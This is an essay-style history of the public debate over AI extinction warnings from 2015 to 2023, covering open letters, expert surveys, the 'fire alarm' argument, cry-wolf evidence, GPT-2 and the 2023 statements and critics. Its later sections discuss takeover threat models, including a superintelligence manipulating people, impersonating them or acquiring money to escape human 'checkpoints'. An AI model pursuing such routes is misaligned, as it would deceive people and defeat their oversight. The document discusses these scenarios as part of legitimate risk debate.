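Some people worried about AI had already tried a quieter approach. Over the first weekend of 2015, the Future of Life Institute, which the MIT physicist Max Tegmark had co-founded to reduce existential risks, gathered researchers in Puerto Rico. On 12 January the institute published an open letter, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence". Tegmark wanted wording that could unite people who feared superintelligence with people like Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who thought one-sided coverage was harming the field's reputation.

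The signatories therefore began with the benefits. *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* quotes their statement that it was time to work on "maximizing the societal benefit of AI" as well as on making it more capable. They suggested that AI might help end disease and poverty, and called for research on how to avoid "potential pitfalls". They asked that AI systems do what we want, and did not mention extinction. Only the twelve-page research agenda attached to the letter raised the possibility of losing control of superintelligent systems, and it did so by quoting Horvitz, who had convened the reassuring panel of 2009. Selman, who also signed, said that the letter should inform the public without alarming it.

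The letter's wording appealed to researchers. *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: Rise of the Machines"* (2015) lists Etzioni among the signatories, along with Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the three best-known pioneers of deep learning. Some of the press still reported the letter as a warning of doom. The wording was so broad that people could sign whether they thought extinction likely or absurd, so nobody could use the signatures to show what researchers believed about the danger.

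Each side cited AI researchers who shared its view. In Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), the writer Ramez Naam pointed out that Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates were not AI researchers, and quoted some researchers who were unworried, including Etzioni. Etzioni thought that the popular nightmare "equates intelligence with autonomy", when a system can be very clever without deciding for itself what to do. In Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander responded with prominent researchers who took the risk seriously. Alexander doubted that this was a controversy in the usual sense. He thought both camps agreed that a few bright people should start work on the problem and that nobody should panic, and mostly disagreed about which of these points to stress.

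### Etzioni's survey and the reply

In September 2016 a panel of academics that included Etzioni published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), the first report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". According to GeekWire, it added that nobody had developed machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent", or was likely to in the near future. In an article reposted by gotcha!, Russell told a reporter he agreed that the threat was not imminent, but wondered whether the outlook was too rosy. Tegmark thought the panel had dismissed the risk of unforeseen advances too hastily.

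Etzioni went further the same month in *MIT Technology Review*, in an article headlined to the effect that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. His evidence was a survey. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI sent an anonymous questionnaire on his behalf in March 2016 to 193 of its fellows, researchers whom it honours for long and significant contributions. Eighty (41%) answered. The only question was "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" The questionnaire used Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including creativity, wisdom and social skills.

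- In the next 10 years: 0%
- In the next 10 to 25 years: 7.5% (6 people)
- In more than 25 years: 67.5% (54 people)
- Never: 25% (20 people)

Etzioni combined the last two groups and concluded that 92.5% of the fellows saw superintelligence as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". One of them had commented that it would take "way, way, way more than" 25 years.

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied that Etzioni had asked experts when they expected superintelligence, not whether it threatened humanity. Russell had taken part in the survey and chosen "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had counted him among the unworried. Dafoe and Russell wrote that the same method could have produced the headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

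Bostrom, by contrast, had asked about the danger when he and the philosopher Vincent Müller surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. One group was the hundred most-cited AI researchers. Dafoe and Russell report that more than half of those who answered in this group gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. The dates also agreed, since more than half thought it would take over 25 years for the chance of human-level AI, an easier target than superintelligence, to reach 50%.

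Dafoe and Russell were right about what Etzioni's survey could show, but their own figure has weaknesses. Only 29 of the hundred researchers answered, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to respond. "On balance bad" also describes a much milder outcome than extinction. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a larger survey from the same year, gives a better idea of researchers' opinions. The median researcher saw a 5% chance that AI would be extremely bad on the whole. Nearly half wanted more safety research, while 11% thought the field already gave it too much priority. Most of these researchers evidently expected AI to turn out well but thought the danger was real.

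Etzioni replied on 2 November. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but maintained that scientists should judge claims about risk by data. He wrote that "time will tell" and did not defend the inference that superintelligence posed no threat because it was far off.

In another interview that year, with GeekWire, Etzioni said that an asteroid was a much more likely threat than AI. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs strikes about once in 100 million years, or roughly a one in a million chance per century. Anyone who rates an AI takeover as much less likely than that needs a very good argument, and Etzioni's was that existing systems did only narrow tasks.

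### The argument from lead time

Dafoe and Russell mainly objected that a catastrophe should not be ignored just because it is far off. They wrote that, by Etzioni's logic, we should also ignore climate change and scold the people who bring it up.

If a dangerous system will arrive in *T* years, and people need *L* years to learn how to make it safe, they have to start within *T* − *L* years. A large *T* is reassuring only if *L* is much smaller. In 2014, MIRI thought that safety would take several decades of careful preparation. If that means 30 years, work had to start by 2020 to be ready by 2050, the median date that the most-cited researchers in Bostrom's survey gave for a 50% chance of human-level AI. Their median date for a 10% chance was 2024, and to be ready by then, work should have started in 1994.

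So Russell could consistently expect superintelligence to be more than 25 years away and still want research to begin at once. MIRI and Bostrom were also consistent, though they said they thought it was further away than most researchers did. Critics accused them all of believing that superintelligence was imminent, which was not their view.

Russell added that confident forecasts of a long wait can suddenly be proved wrong. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Within 24 hours Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. There are opposite examples, such as fusion power, which has disappointed people for decades. But Rutherford's error does not have to be typical to show that an expert's confidence is not enough to rule out a surprise.

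A more serious difficulty is that nobody knew *L*, and early work may not reduce it. If you don't know what kind of machine you will have to make safe, you may spend years on the wrong problem. This happened to some extent, because much early theory was about machines whose designers write down an explicit goal, while today's models acquire their tendencies in training. But in 2017 safety researchers helped develop a method of training systems on people's judgments of their behaviour, which companies later used to make chatbots helpful. This difficulty is an objection to particular research, and gives no reason to call the concern itself hysterical.

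### How "premature" has fared

The critics were right about the short term. None of the 80 fellows who answered Etzioni's survey expected superintelligence within ten years, and by March 2026 nobody had built a machine that beat the best humans in practically every field. Stone and colleagues were also right that no threat was imminent in 2016. The prediction of "more than 25 years", which some fellows chose, can't be confirmed before 2041.

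However, they underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In 2016 Etzioni told Inverse about a $50,000 contest to write a program that could pass an eighth-grade science test. Some 8,000 teams competed, and none scored above 60%, even on the multiple-choice questions alone. Three years later his own institute had a program that scored over 90% on such questions. Brooks hoped at best for AI with the intentionality of a lizard by 2044, but by 2026 models can explain how a cat differs from a salamander and often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Brooks was more accurate about robots. Robohub reported in November 2026 that the latest AI100 report still lists AI with a body as an open grand challenge.

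More recent forecasters have also mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

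Some forecasts missed by a wide margin. In August 2025 Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, followed in November, 28 years before the median date.

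Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and several were his own. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) is less favorable to the optimists. Of five famous predictions due by September, only the one that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The failures include Hinton's claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. These results are compatible with Todd's, because the Ledger collects the most prominent predictions and Todd looked mostly at what typical forecasters expected. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. According to Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026), the 2026 AI100 panel thinks that improving models by making them bigger is reaching its limits.

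Fast progress weakens the claim that the danger is too distant to discuss, and it leaves less time for safety work. Etzioni was right that intelligence and autonomy are different, but companies have found that customers want both. The research group METR measures the longest tasks that a model can complete on its own with 80% reliability, based on how long the tasks take people. Todd reports that most forecasters expected models to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and models did so in April.

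But none of these forecasts was about takeover. A machine that proves theorems and works alone for hours has some of the abilities a takeover would require. Whether it would ever attempt one depends on what goals training gives it and whether people can detect and correct bad ones. We can learn very little about either from a benchmark score. AI's progress has disproved the claim, made in 2015, that it would stay weak for centuries, but not the claim that capable AI would remain under control.

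Etzioni later named some advances that would change his mind. *New article from Oren Etzioni* lists them as canaries in a coal mine: fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, programs that formulate their own learning problems, and limited versions of the Turing test. One such test asks what a pronoun refers to, such as whether "it" means the ball or the table when a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". Selman's slides had credited this example to Etzioni and listed common sense among the unknowns. Current models answer such questions easily, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, so at least some of Etzioni's warning signs have appeared.

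## 2017 to 2022: when an uncertain danger justifies a public warning

Etzioni's canaries are useful only if people agree on what they signal. In his October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people would never agree. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Yudkowsky thought that nothing short of a working AGI would make it socially safe to say that one was near, so people who put off worrying until then would start too late.

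### The smoke-filled room

The argument starts from a classic experiment in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latané and Darley, 1968), in which students filled out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Of the students who sat alone, 75% responded to the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. When three real students sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing, even once the smoke made them cough. If each of the three had been as likely to respond as a student alone, at least one would have responded in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³).

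Yudkowsky attributes this to embarrassment. Each student tries to look calm while checking how the others react, and sees them looking calm too. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else does, so people can leave without looking foolish.

He gives several reasons why AI will have no such alarm. Even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. In 1901, two years before he helped to achieve powered flight, Wilbur Wright said it was fifty years away. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but he achieved one three years later. People can also explain away any impressive feat. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, many concluded that chess was easier than they had thought. The signs that sceptical researchers said would convince them,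 such as knowing how to build an AGI themselves, would appear only when somebody was about to finish one.

Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said AI would not score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles that Etzioni also used as a test. A few months later the best score rose to about 70%, so the prediction had not failed when Yudkowsky wrote about it, but it looked less secure.

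His claim about signs has held up well. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* suggests that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could have served as an alarm if people had agreed beforehand on what it would mean. AI has since reached that standard, and experts still disagree about how close AGI is. But he overestimated how much embarrassment would keep people quiet. By 2023, before anyone had built an AGI, many leading researchers were warning of extinction under their own names.

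### Do people need an alarm?

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, doubts that fire alarms work as Yudkowsky describes. Grace (2021) points to a filmed rerun of the experiment in which an alarm also rang, and the people sitting with actors still did not leave. She suspects that alarms mostly help because they wake people up, because they make an unbearable noise, or because someone in authority insists that everyone leave.

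In her view, concern usually builds without an alarm, with each person who speaks up making it a little less embarrassing for the next. For example, a few scientists worried that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences found strong support for their hypothesis, and several countries then banned some uses of the chemicals. A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms*, the version of her essay on the forum LessWrong, asked how she would explain Chernobyl, COVID-19 and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. These cases show that concern can grow too slowly, but not that an alarm would have helped. Engineers objected to the *Challenger* launch the night before, and managers overruled them.

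Grace also asks whether the groups in the smoke were the ones making the mistake, since there was no fire and people on their own may be too jumpy. Students who had stayed said afterwards that they had thought the smoke was steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Two thought it was a truth gas meant to make them answer honestly, and this did not seem to bother them.

The result may not apply to clearer emergencies either. Skeptoid, a podcast that examines popular beliefs, describes a study of camera footage from real public conflicts, in which somebody intervened about 90% of the time, and more often when more people were around. But a fight is much less ambiguous than smoke. Each person may also still have been less likely to act in a crowd. If ten bystanders each have an independent 20% chance of stepping in, somebody will step in 89% of the time.

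A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's essay compared the surprised experts to someone rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up, who should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before rolling the 1. So an expert can say "decades away" right up to the breakthrough without having reasoned badly. This supports Yudkowsky's view that people will get little notice, but it weakens his suggestion that the experts weren't thinking.

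The smoke-room experiment is a good reason not to treat people's calm, including your own, as evidence of safety. But a group would look just as calm in a room full of steam, so the experiment doesn't give you reason to believe there is a fire. To decide whether to warn anyone, you also need some idea of how likely the danger is.

### How likely must the danger be?

Suppose that a warning does 1 unit of harm by using money and attention and causing worry, and that the disaster would do 1,000 units. Most warnings change little, so suppose this one would avert a real disaster only 5% of the time. If *p* is the chance that the danger is real, the warning prevents *p* × 0.05 × 1,000, or 50*p*, units of harm on average. It does more good than harm when 50*p* is greater than 1, that is, when *p* is above 2%.

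If a false alarm adds another unit of loss through damaged credibility, the expected loss from warning rises to 1 + (1 − *p*), or 2 − *p*, because the alarm is false with probability 1 − *p*. The warning is worth giving when 50*p* > 2 − *p*, so *p* has to exceed 2/51, or about 3.9%. At 5% it is worth giving, even though 19 out of 20 such warnings will be false.

The answer depends heavily on the other numbers. This table gives the value that *p* must exceed for a warning to pay:

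| Chance of averting a real disaster | False alarm costs no credibility | False alarm costs 1 | False alarm costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20% | 33% | 73% |
| 5% | 2% | 3.9% | 18% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2.2% |

A warning that leaves people with nothing useful to do belongs in the top row, so the research on fear appeals matters here. A warning could also make things worse, for example by drawing ambitious people into building the dangerous machine. If a warning makes things worse on balance, no value of *p* is high enough to justify it.

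With AI, people mainly disagree about *p*. The median researcher in the 2016 survey gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, which is above the 3.9% threshold. Etzioni thought an asteroid strike was much more likely than an AI catastrophe, which puts his estimate far below it. Both could apply the formula correctly and reach opposite conclusions.

Averaging the experts' estimates doesn't settle whether to give a warning, because the answer depends on which average is used. If one expert says 10% and another says 0.1%, the ordinary average is about 5%, which justifies the warning. The geometric mean, which multiplies the two numbers and takes the square root, is 1%, which is too low to justify it. It is more useful to argue about the reasons behind each estimate, or to look for a warning with drawbacks small enough to satisfy both experts. At 0.1% the expected benefit is 0.05, so a warning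 whose drawbacks total less than that would still be justified. The mildly worded open letter of 2015 was probably close to this.

Some people treat extinction as an infinite loss because it would also prevent all future generations. Any possible extinction danger then justifies a warning, whatever the warning's consequences. But the same reasoning supports the opposite warning, that without superintelligence humanity will one day fail to stop a plague or an asteroid. Both losses are infinite, so comparing them can't show which warning to prefer.

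A huge but finite loss causes a similar problem. If the loss is a billion units, the 2% threshold drops to one in 50 million, and nobody can estimate such a small probability for something that has never happened. People who put the chance of a takeover at several percent don't need this argument, and they weaken their case by using it.

### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

How much credibility people lose by raising false alarms is partly an empirical question. Much of the evidence on this cry-wolf effect comes from American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. These warnings are expensive even when no tornado comes. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that between 1996 and 2004 Americans spent 234 million hours a year under tornado warnings, and values that time at $2.7 billion a year.

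*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) provides the clearest sign of a cry-wolf effect. It compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, allowing for other differences such as the strength of the storm. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14 to 32% higher. But the study did not observe whether people had ignored the warnings.

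Surveys that asked people how they responded to warnings have produced conflicting results. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of households contacted within a month of a tornado warning. Those in counties with higher false alarm rates were less likely to have taken shelter or other precautions, but the actual rate did not predict how common people thought false alarms were. False alarms may have made people complacent without their having an accurate sense of how common the alarms were, or something else about those counties could explain the difference.

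Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found no link between a county's actual false-alarm rate for tornado warnings and how people responded to them. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take precautions. The actual rate averaged 87 to 88% and was high almost everywhere in the sample, which may have made an effect hard to detect.

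An experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn avoids comparing different places. Participants decided whether to salt roads on cold nights, using computer advice that was often wrong. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that when false alarms rose from 64% to 68% of the recommendations, people trusted the advice less and followed it less often. The effect was moderate. Lim and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence against a cry-wolf effect, because lowering the false alarm rate did not significantly improve compliance.

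So false alarms probably do some harm, but people don't stop listening after a few of them. Staying silent can also damage credibility. A study by Ripberger and colleagues, which Lim and colleagues summarise, found that missed tornadoes reduced trust in the National Weather Service, as false alarms did. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters missed more storms and gave shorter notice because they had begun to demand stronger evidence before warning anyone. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies that being open about mistakes can reduce scepticism.

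The comparison with tornado warnings applies only loosely to AI. A tornado warning comes from one agency and expires within hours, so people soon learn whether it was false. Warnings of an AI takeover come from many people who disagree with each other, and most have no expiry date. The people giving these warnings therefore can't be clearly refuted, but they also can't build up a record of being right.

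### Why both sides cite Y2K

To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so many computers would have read 2000 as 1900. People feared that banks, power grids and aircraft would fail at midnight on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong.

Critics of AI warnings see the Y2K bug as a typical technological doomsday, one that was predicted and didn't happen. People who worry about AI answer that the danger passed because programmers had worked on it for years.

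Countries that prepared less for Y2K, such as Italy and Russia, also had few serious failures, which suggests that at least some of the spending was unnecessary. But they depended less on computers in some areas and used software that companies elsewhere had already repaired, so their experience doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had acted. The bug was real, but the predictions of collapse were probably exaggerated.

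Y2K is a poor guide to AI because programmers knew what the fault was, when it would occur and how to correct it, while nobody knows any of these things about an AI takeover. This makes AI warnings harder to justify, since there is less evidence that the danger is real. It also makes it less certain that the danger will pass without much harm, as Y2K did, because nobody has a fix ready.

### GPT-2, the model "too dangerous to release"

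On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of text for several plausible paragraphs. The company published a small version and held back the full one because it feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI did not warn of a takeover, and it called the decision an experiment that might prove wrong. Headlines reduced this to the claim that the AI was too dangerous to release.

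OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two recent graduates published a replica of the full model. OpenAI released the full model itself on 5 November and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Hindsight is a fairer test of the GPT-2 warning than of the Y2K warnings, because nobody made GPT-2 safe before its release. OpenAI released the full model and no wave of abuse followed, so the fear about that model was a false alarm. But the broader fear about the technology was mostly early, since later models write much better and criminals do use them for spam and phishing. The precaution also did little harm, because it delayed by nine months a program that few people needed.

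Critics have since cited GPT-2 as proof that AI companies raise false alarms. The episode is reasonable evidence that a company can misjudge how people will use its product, but weak evidence about takeover, which OpenAI had not mentioned. Still, people who remember only the headline may trust all AI warnings less, including those from researchers who had nothing to do with GPT-2. A company has less reason to avoid false alarms when others bear some of the harm.

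### Have the warners cried wolf?

New technologies don't always set off fears of the apocalypse, though people who accuse the warners of crying wolf sometimes mean that they do. The investor Sarah Guo argued at the DealBook Summit in December 2024 that every new technology sets off such fears, citing trains and electricity. Victorian doctors worried that the motion of trains drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared overhead wires after these had killed people, but neither group expected humanity to die out. In 2008 a man in Hawaii did sue to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, but physicists overwhelmingly agreed that he was wrong. With AI, by contrast, many leading experts are worried.

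Nanotechnology is a better precedent for the critics. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler, who founded much of the field, warned that tiny self-copying machines could destroy all life on Earth. Nobody has built one, and he later argued that manufacturers would not need them. So an expert can be wrong about extinction, though one case is weak evidence of how often this happens.

The other version of the charge concerns AI itself. At the same summit, the journalist Kevin Roose said that people were starting to discount the warnings because AI systems kept coming out and "keep not ending the world". This would be a serious objection if the people giving the warnings had predicted that those systems would end the world. One writer who shares their worries asked on Twitter for specific predictions of catastrophe that had since proved false, and received none that qualified. The search was small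 and mostly reached sympathetic readers, so it can't show that no such predictions exist.

Some regulatory proposals do look excessive now. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, placed models trained with as few as 10²³ arithmetic operations in a class that might threaten humanity's existence if badly misaligned. Companies had already released models above that limit, and no catastrophe followed. Defenders reply that asking for precautions is different from predicting disaster. They are right, as the 5% example shows, but such a low threshold still implies a judgment about which models could be dangerous, and that judgment was too cautious.

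Some people who warn about AI have also been wrong about timing. Musk, for example, expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky has largely avoided giving dates, which is consistent with his view that nobody can time the breakthrough but leaves critics with no date by which they could call his warning false. Geoffrey Hinton took more of a risk in 2023, when he said that AI smarter than people would probably arrive in 5 to 20 years. Some critics already call this a false alarm, but the period he gave runs until 2043.

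## 2023: extinction warnings reach the public and are accused of distracting it

Hinton made that forecast in the spring of 2023, when warnings of extinction spread from specialists to front pages. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November, and millions of people had since talked to it and received fluent answers.

### Three warnings in ten weeks

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the careful open letter of 2015, published a much blunter one, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. It asked whether we should develop "nonhuman minds" that might replace us, and whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization". It also warned of propaganda and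 lost jobs, and called for watermarks on AI-generated media and legal liability for harm. Within days more than 1,100 people had signed, according to Fortune (2023), including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The count later passed 31,000, but none of the leading labs announced a pause.

Hinton left Google at the start of May. In an interview quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI*, he explained that he could not talk freely about safety while the company paid him. In the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, he said chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people, as far as he could tell, but "soon may be". One reason he gave was that many copies of a model can learn separately and instantly share what they learn, as if 10,000 people all knew whatever any one of them had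 learned. He did not support a halt to AI development. He expected AI to do more good than harm in the short term, and thought China would pull ahead if the United States stopped.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. It put reducing the "risk of extinction from AI" among the world's priorities, beside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 people had signed by then. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and notes that nobody from Meta's leadership had signed. The statement contains no probability, date or remedy, so the signatories could disagree about all three. But people who thought extinction absurd could not honestly sign it, although they could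 honestly have signed the 2015 letter.

### "Until the hysteria dissipates"

Critics had already made the accusation of hysteria in print by then. On 1 May, Grady and Castro (2023), in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, asked policymakers to put off any new law aimed at generative AI "until the hysteria dissipates". They worked for the Center for Data Innovation, an offshoot of the think tank that had given Musk and Hawking its Luddite award. A few days after the Statement, Lewis (2023), in *The problem with AI apocalypticism*, complained of "a whole heap of doom-mongering" by elites with a low opinion of humanity.

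James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tried to show that such fears are always wrong. In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, he calls AI the latest in a series of panics and cites earlier predictions that failed. In 1964 the *New Republic* announced an age of famine, but an age of obesity followed. In the early 1970s some writers thought the earth could not sustain four billion people, but it now has eight billion. In 2019 a pundit predicted that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions, but Covid-19 killed seven million in three years.

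These examples are less reassuring than they look. Seven million is only the number of recorded Covid deaths. The World Health Organization estimates that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have in normal years, so the pundit was not far off. New high-yield crops helped to prevent the famines, much as programmers helped to prevent trouble from the Y2K bug. The list also couldn't include a correct warning of human extinction, because nobody would have survived to write it. Lewis thinks nuclear war did threaten humanity's existence, so he needs a reason to reject the warning that AI does too.

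Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also appealed to history. Fortune (2023) reported that in November he recalled moral panics about video games, radio and the bicycle, and a prediction from ten years earlier that truck drivers would have vanished by 2023. The investor Marc Andreessen had made a similar argument in June. Andrew Ng, who had compared fear of evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, found Andreessen's argument sound but noted that this time prominent scientists shared the fear.

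In July Clegg had argued that existential warnings were about models that did not exist. According to The Irish Times' *Talk of AI dangers has 'run ahead of the technology'* (2023), he called the models that Meta was giving away "quite stupid". This was a fair description, and Hinton too had said that the machines were not yet our equals. But the warnings were mostly about later models, which might not be as limited as those of 2023.

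In June, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). BOOM's *‘Preposterously Ridiculous’* reports that he expected computers to become more intelligent than people, though not for many years, and thought that "if you realise it's not safe you just don't build it". His last point is about what companies and governments will do and has little to do with the technology.

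### Looking for a route to extinction

Ng discussed the Statement in June in *Existential Risk?*, a letter to his readers. He respected Hinton and Bengio but could not see how AI could lead to extinction. He saw risks such as bias, wrong answers, lost jobs and concentrated power, and thought the benefits outweighed them. He promised to keep an open mind and ask people who were worried what dangers they had in mind. By October he was arguing that the warnings themselves did harm.

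Being unable to picture how AI could cause human extinction is weak evidence that it can't. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can't say how they will lose, but should still expect to lose. But the comparison supports the warnings only if the people giving them can show that AI will be far more capable than humans and will work against them.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, looks at possible routes to extinction in more detail. Species have wiped out others by competing for resources, hunting, and changing the environment, and they argue that AI can do none of these by itself. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would have reason to preserve us, as we have reason to preserve the plants that make our oxygen. It could do without us only if mining, shipping, power generation and chip-making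 were all automated. They describe each step towards such an economy as a "checkpoint" at which people could stop, and say the same of giving AI control of nuclear or biological weapons and of building ever more data centres.

Richards and colleagues object to making the risk of extinction by AI a global priority, but they don't say that extinction is impossible, and they want some research on it to continue.

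Their point about dependence is a good reason to doubt that a machine would kill everyone soon after becoming superintelligent. It is a weaker objection to a slower takeover, in which the machine keeps people alive while it needs them. A machine could also need people without obeying them. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, suggest that a superintelligence could get what it needed by making money on financial markets, swaying public opinion or impersonating people. Richards and colleagues had anticipated that it might manipulate people, and proposed teaching the public about AI and building tools against today's scams and misinformation. Those measures are worth taking anyway, but defences against ordinary fraudsters are unlikely to stop a much cleverer machine.

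Checkpoints also work only if people recognise them and agree to stop. Swoboda and colleagues observe that the pause letter was an attempt to use one. It failed, even though tens of thousands of people signed it. LeCun's advice not to build unsafe systems has the same weakness, because every company would have to see the danger and give up an advantage to its rivals. Hinton's remark about China shows why some would refuse.

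Critics also doubted that the signatories believed what they had signed. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after the Statement, suggests that if the industry leaders who signed thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill us all, they should shut their data centres. Richards and colleagues ask why people who believe this don't want to ban AI research or bomb the computers. But someone who thinks the danger is 5% likely and some years away can reasonably want regulation without wanting either. The question is harder for the chief executives who signed and kept building AI. They could answer, conveniently but perhaps correctly, that a company that stops alone only hands the lead to someone less careful.

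### The harms already happening

The pause letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the dangers of large language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, agreed with a few of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype". They said the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing, as companies exploited workers and took data without permission, synthetic media spread, and power became concentrated in a few hands. They wanted to hear from people such as artists whose work had been stolen and workers traumatised by filtering what the systems produced. They also thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" made the machines seem responsible for what their builders did.

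"None" is a little unfair, since the signatories had asked about propaganda and jobs and did not want "unelected tech leaders" to decide such matters. But they mostly described these as future risks, and did not mention the artists or the traumatised workers. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have" (Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

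Other critics repeated the charge after Hinton's resignation. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, warned against "sci-fi" that is "dressed up as science". Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, compared the warnings to ghost stories that children tell until everyone is terrified. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she said the warnings distract people from the handful of corporations that control the technology.

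Whittaker also complained about who gets heard. Google had forced out Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", in 2020, and Whittaker did not remember Hinton supporting colleagues who protested at the company. Hinton had now told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker has a point about the uneven treatment, but it doesn't show that Hinton's warning was wrong.

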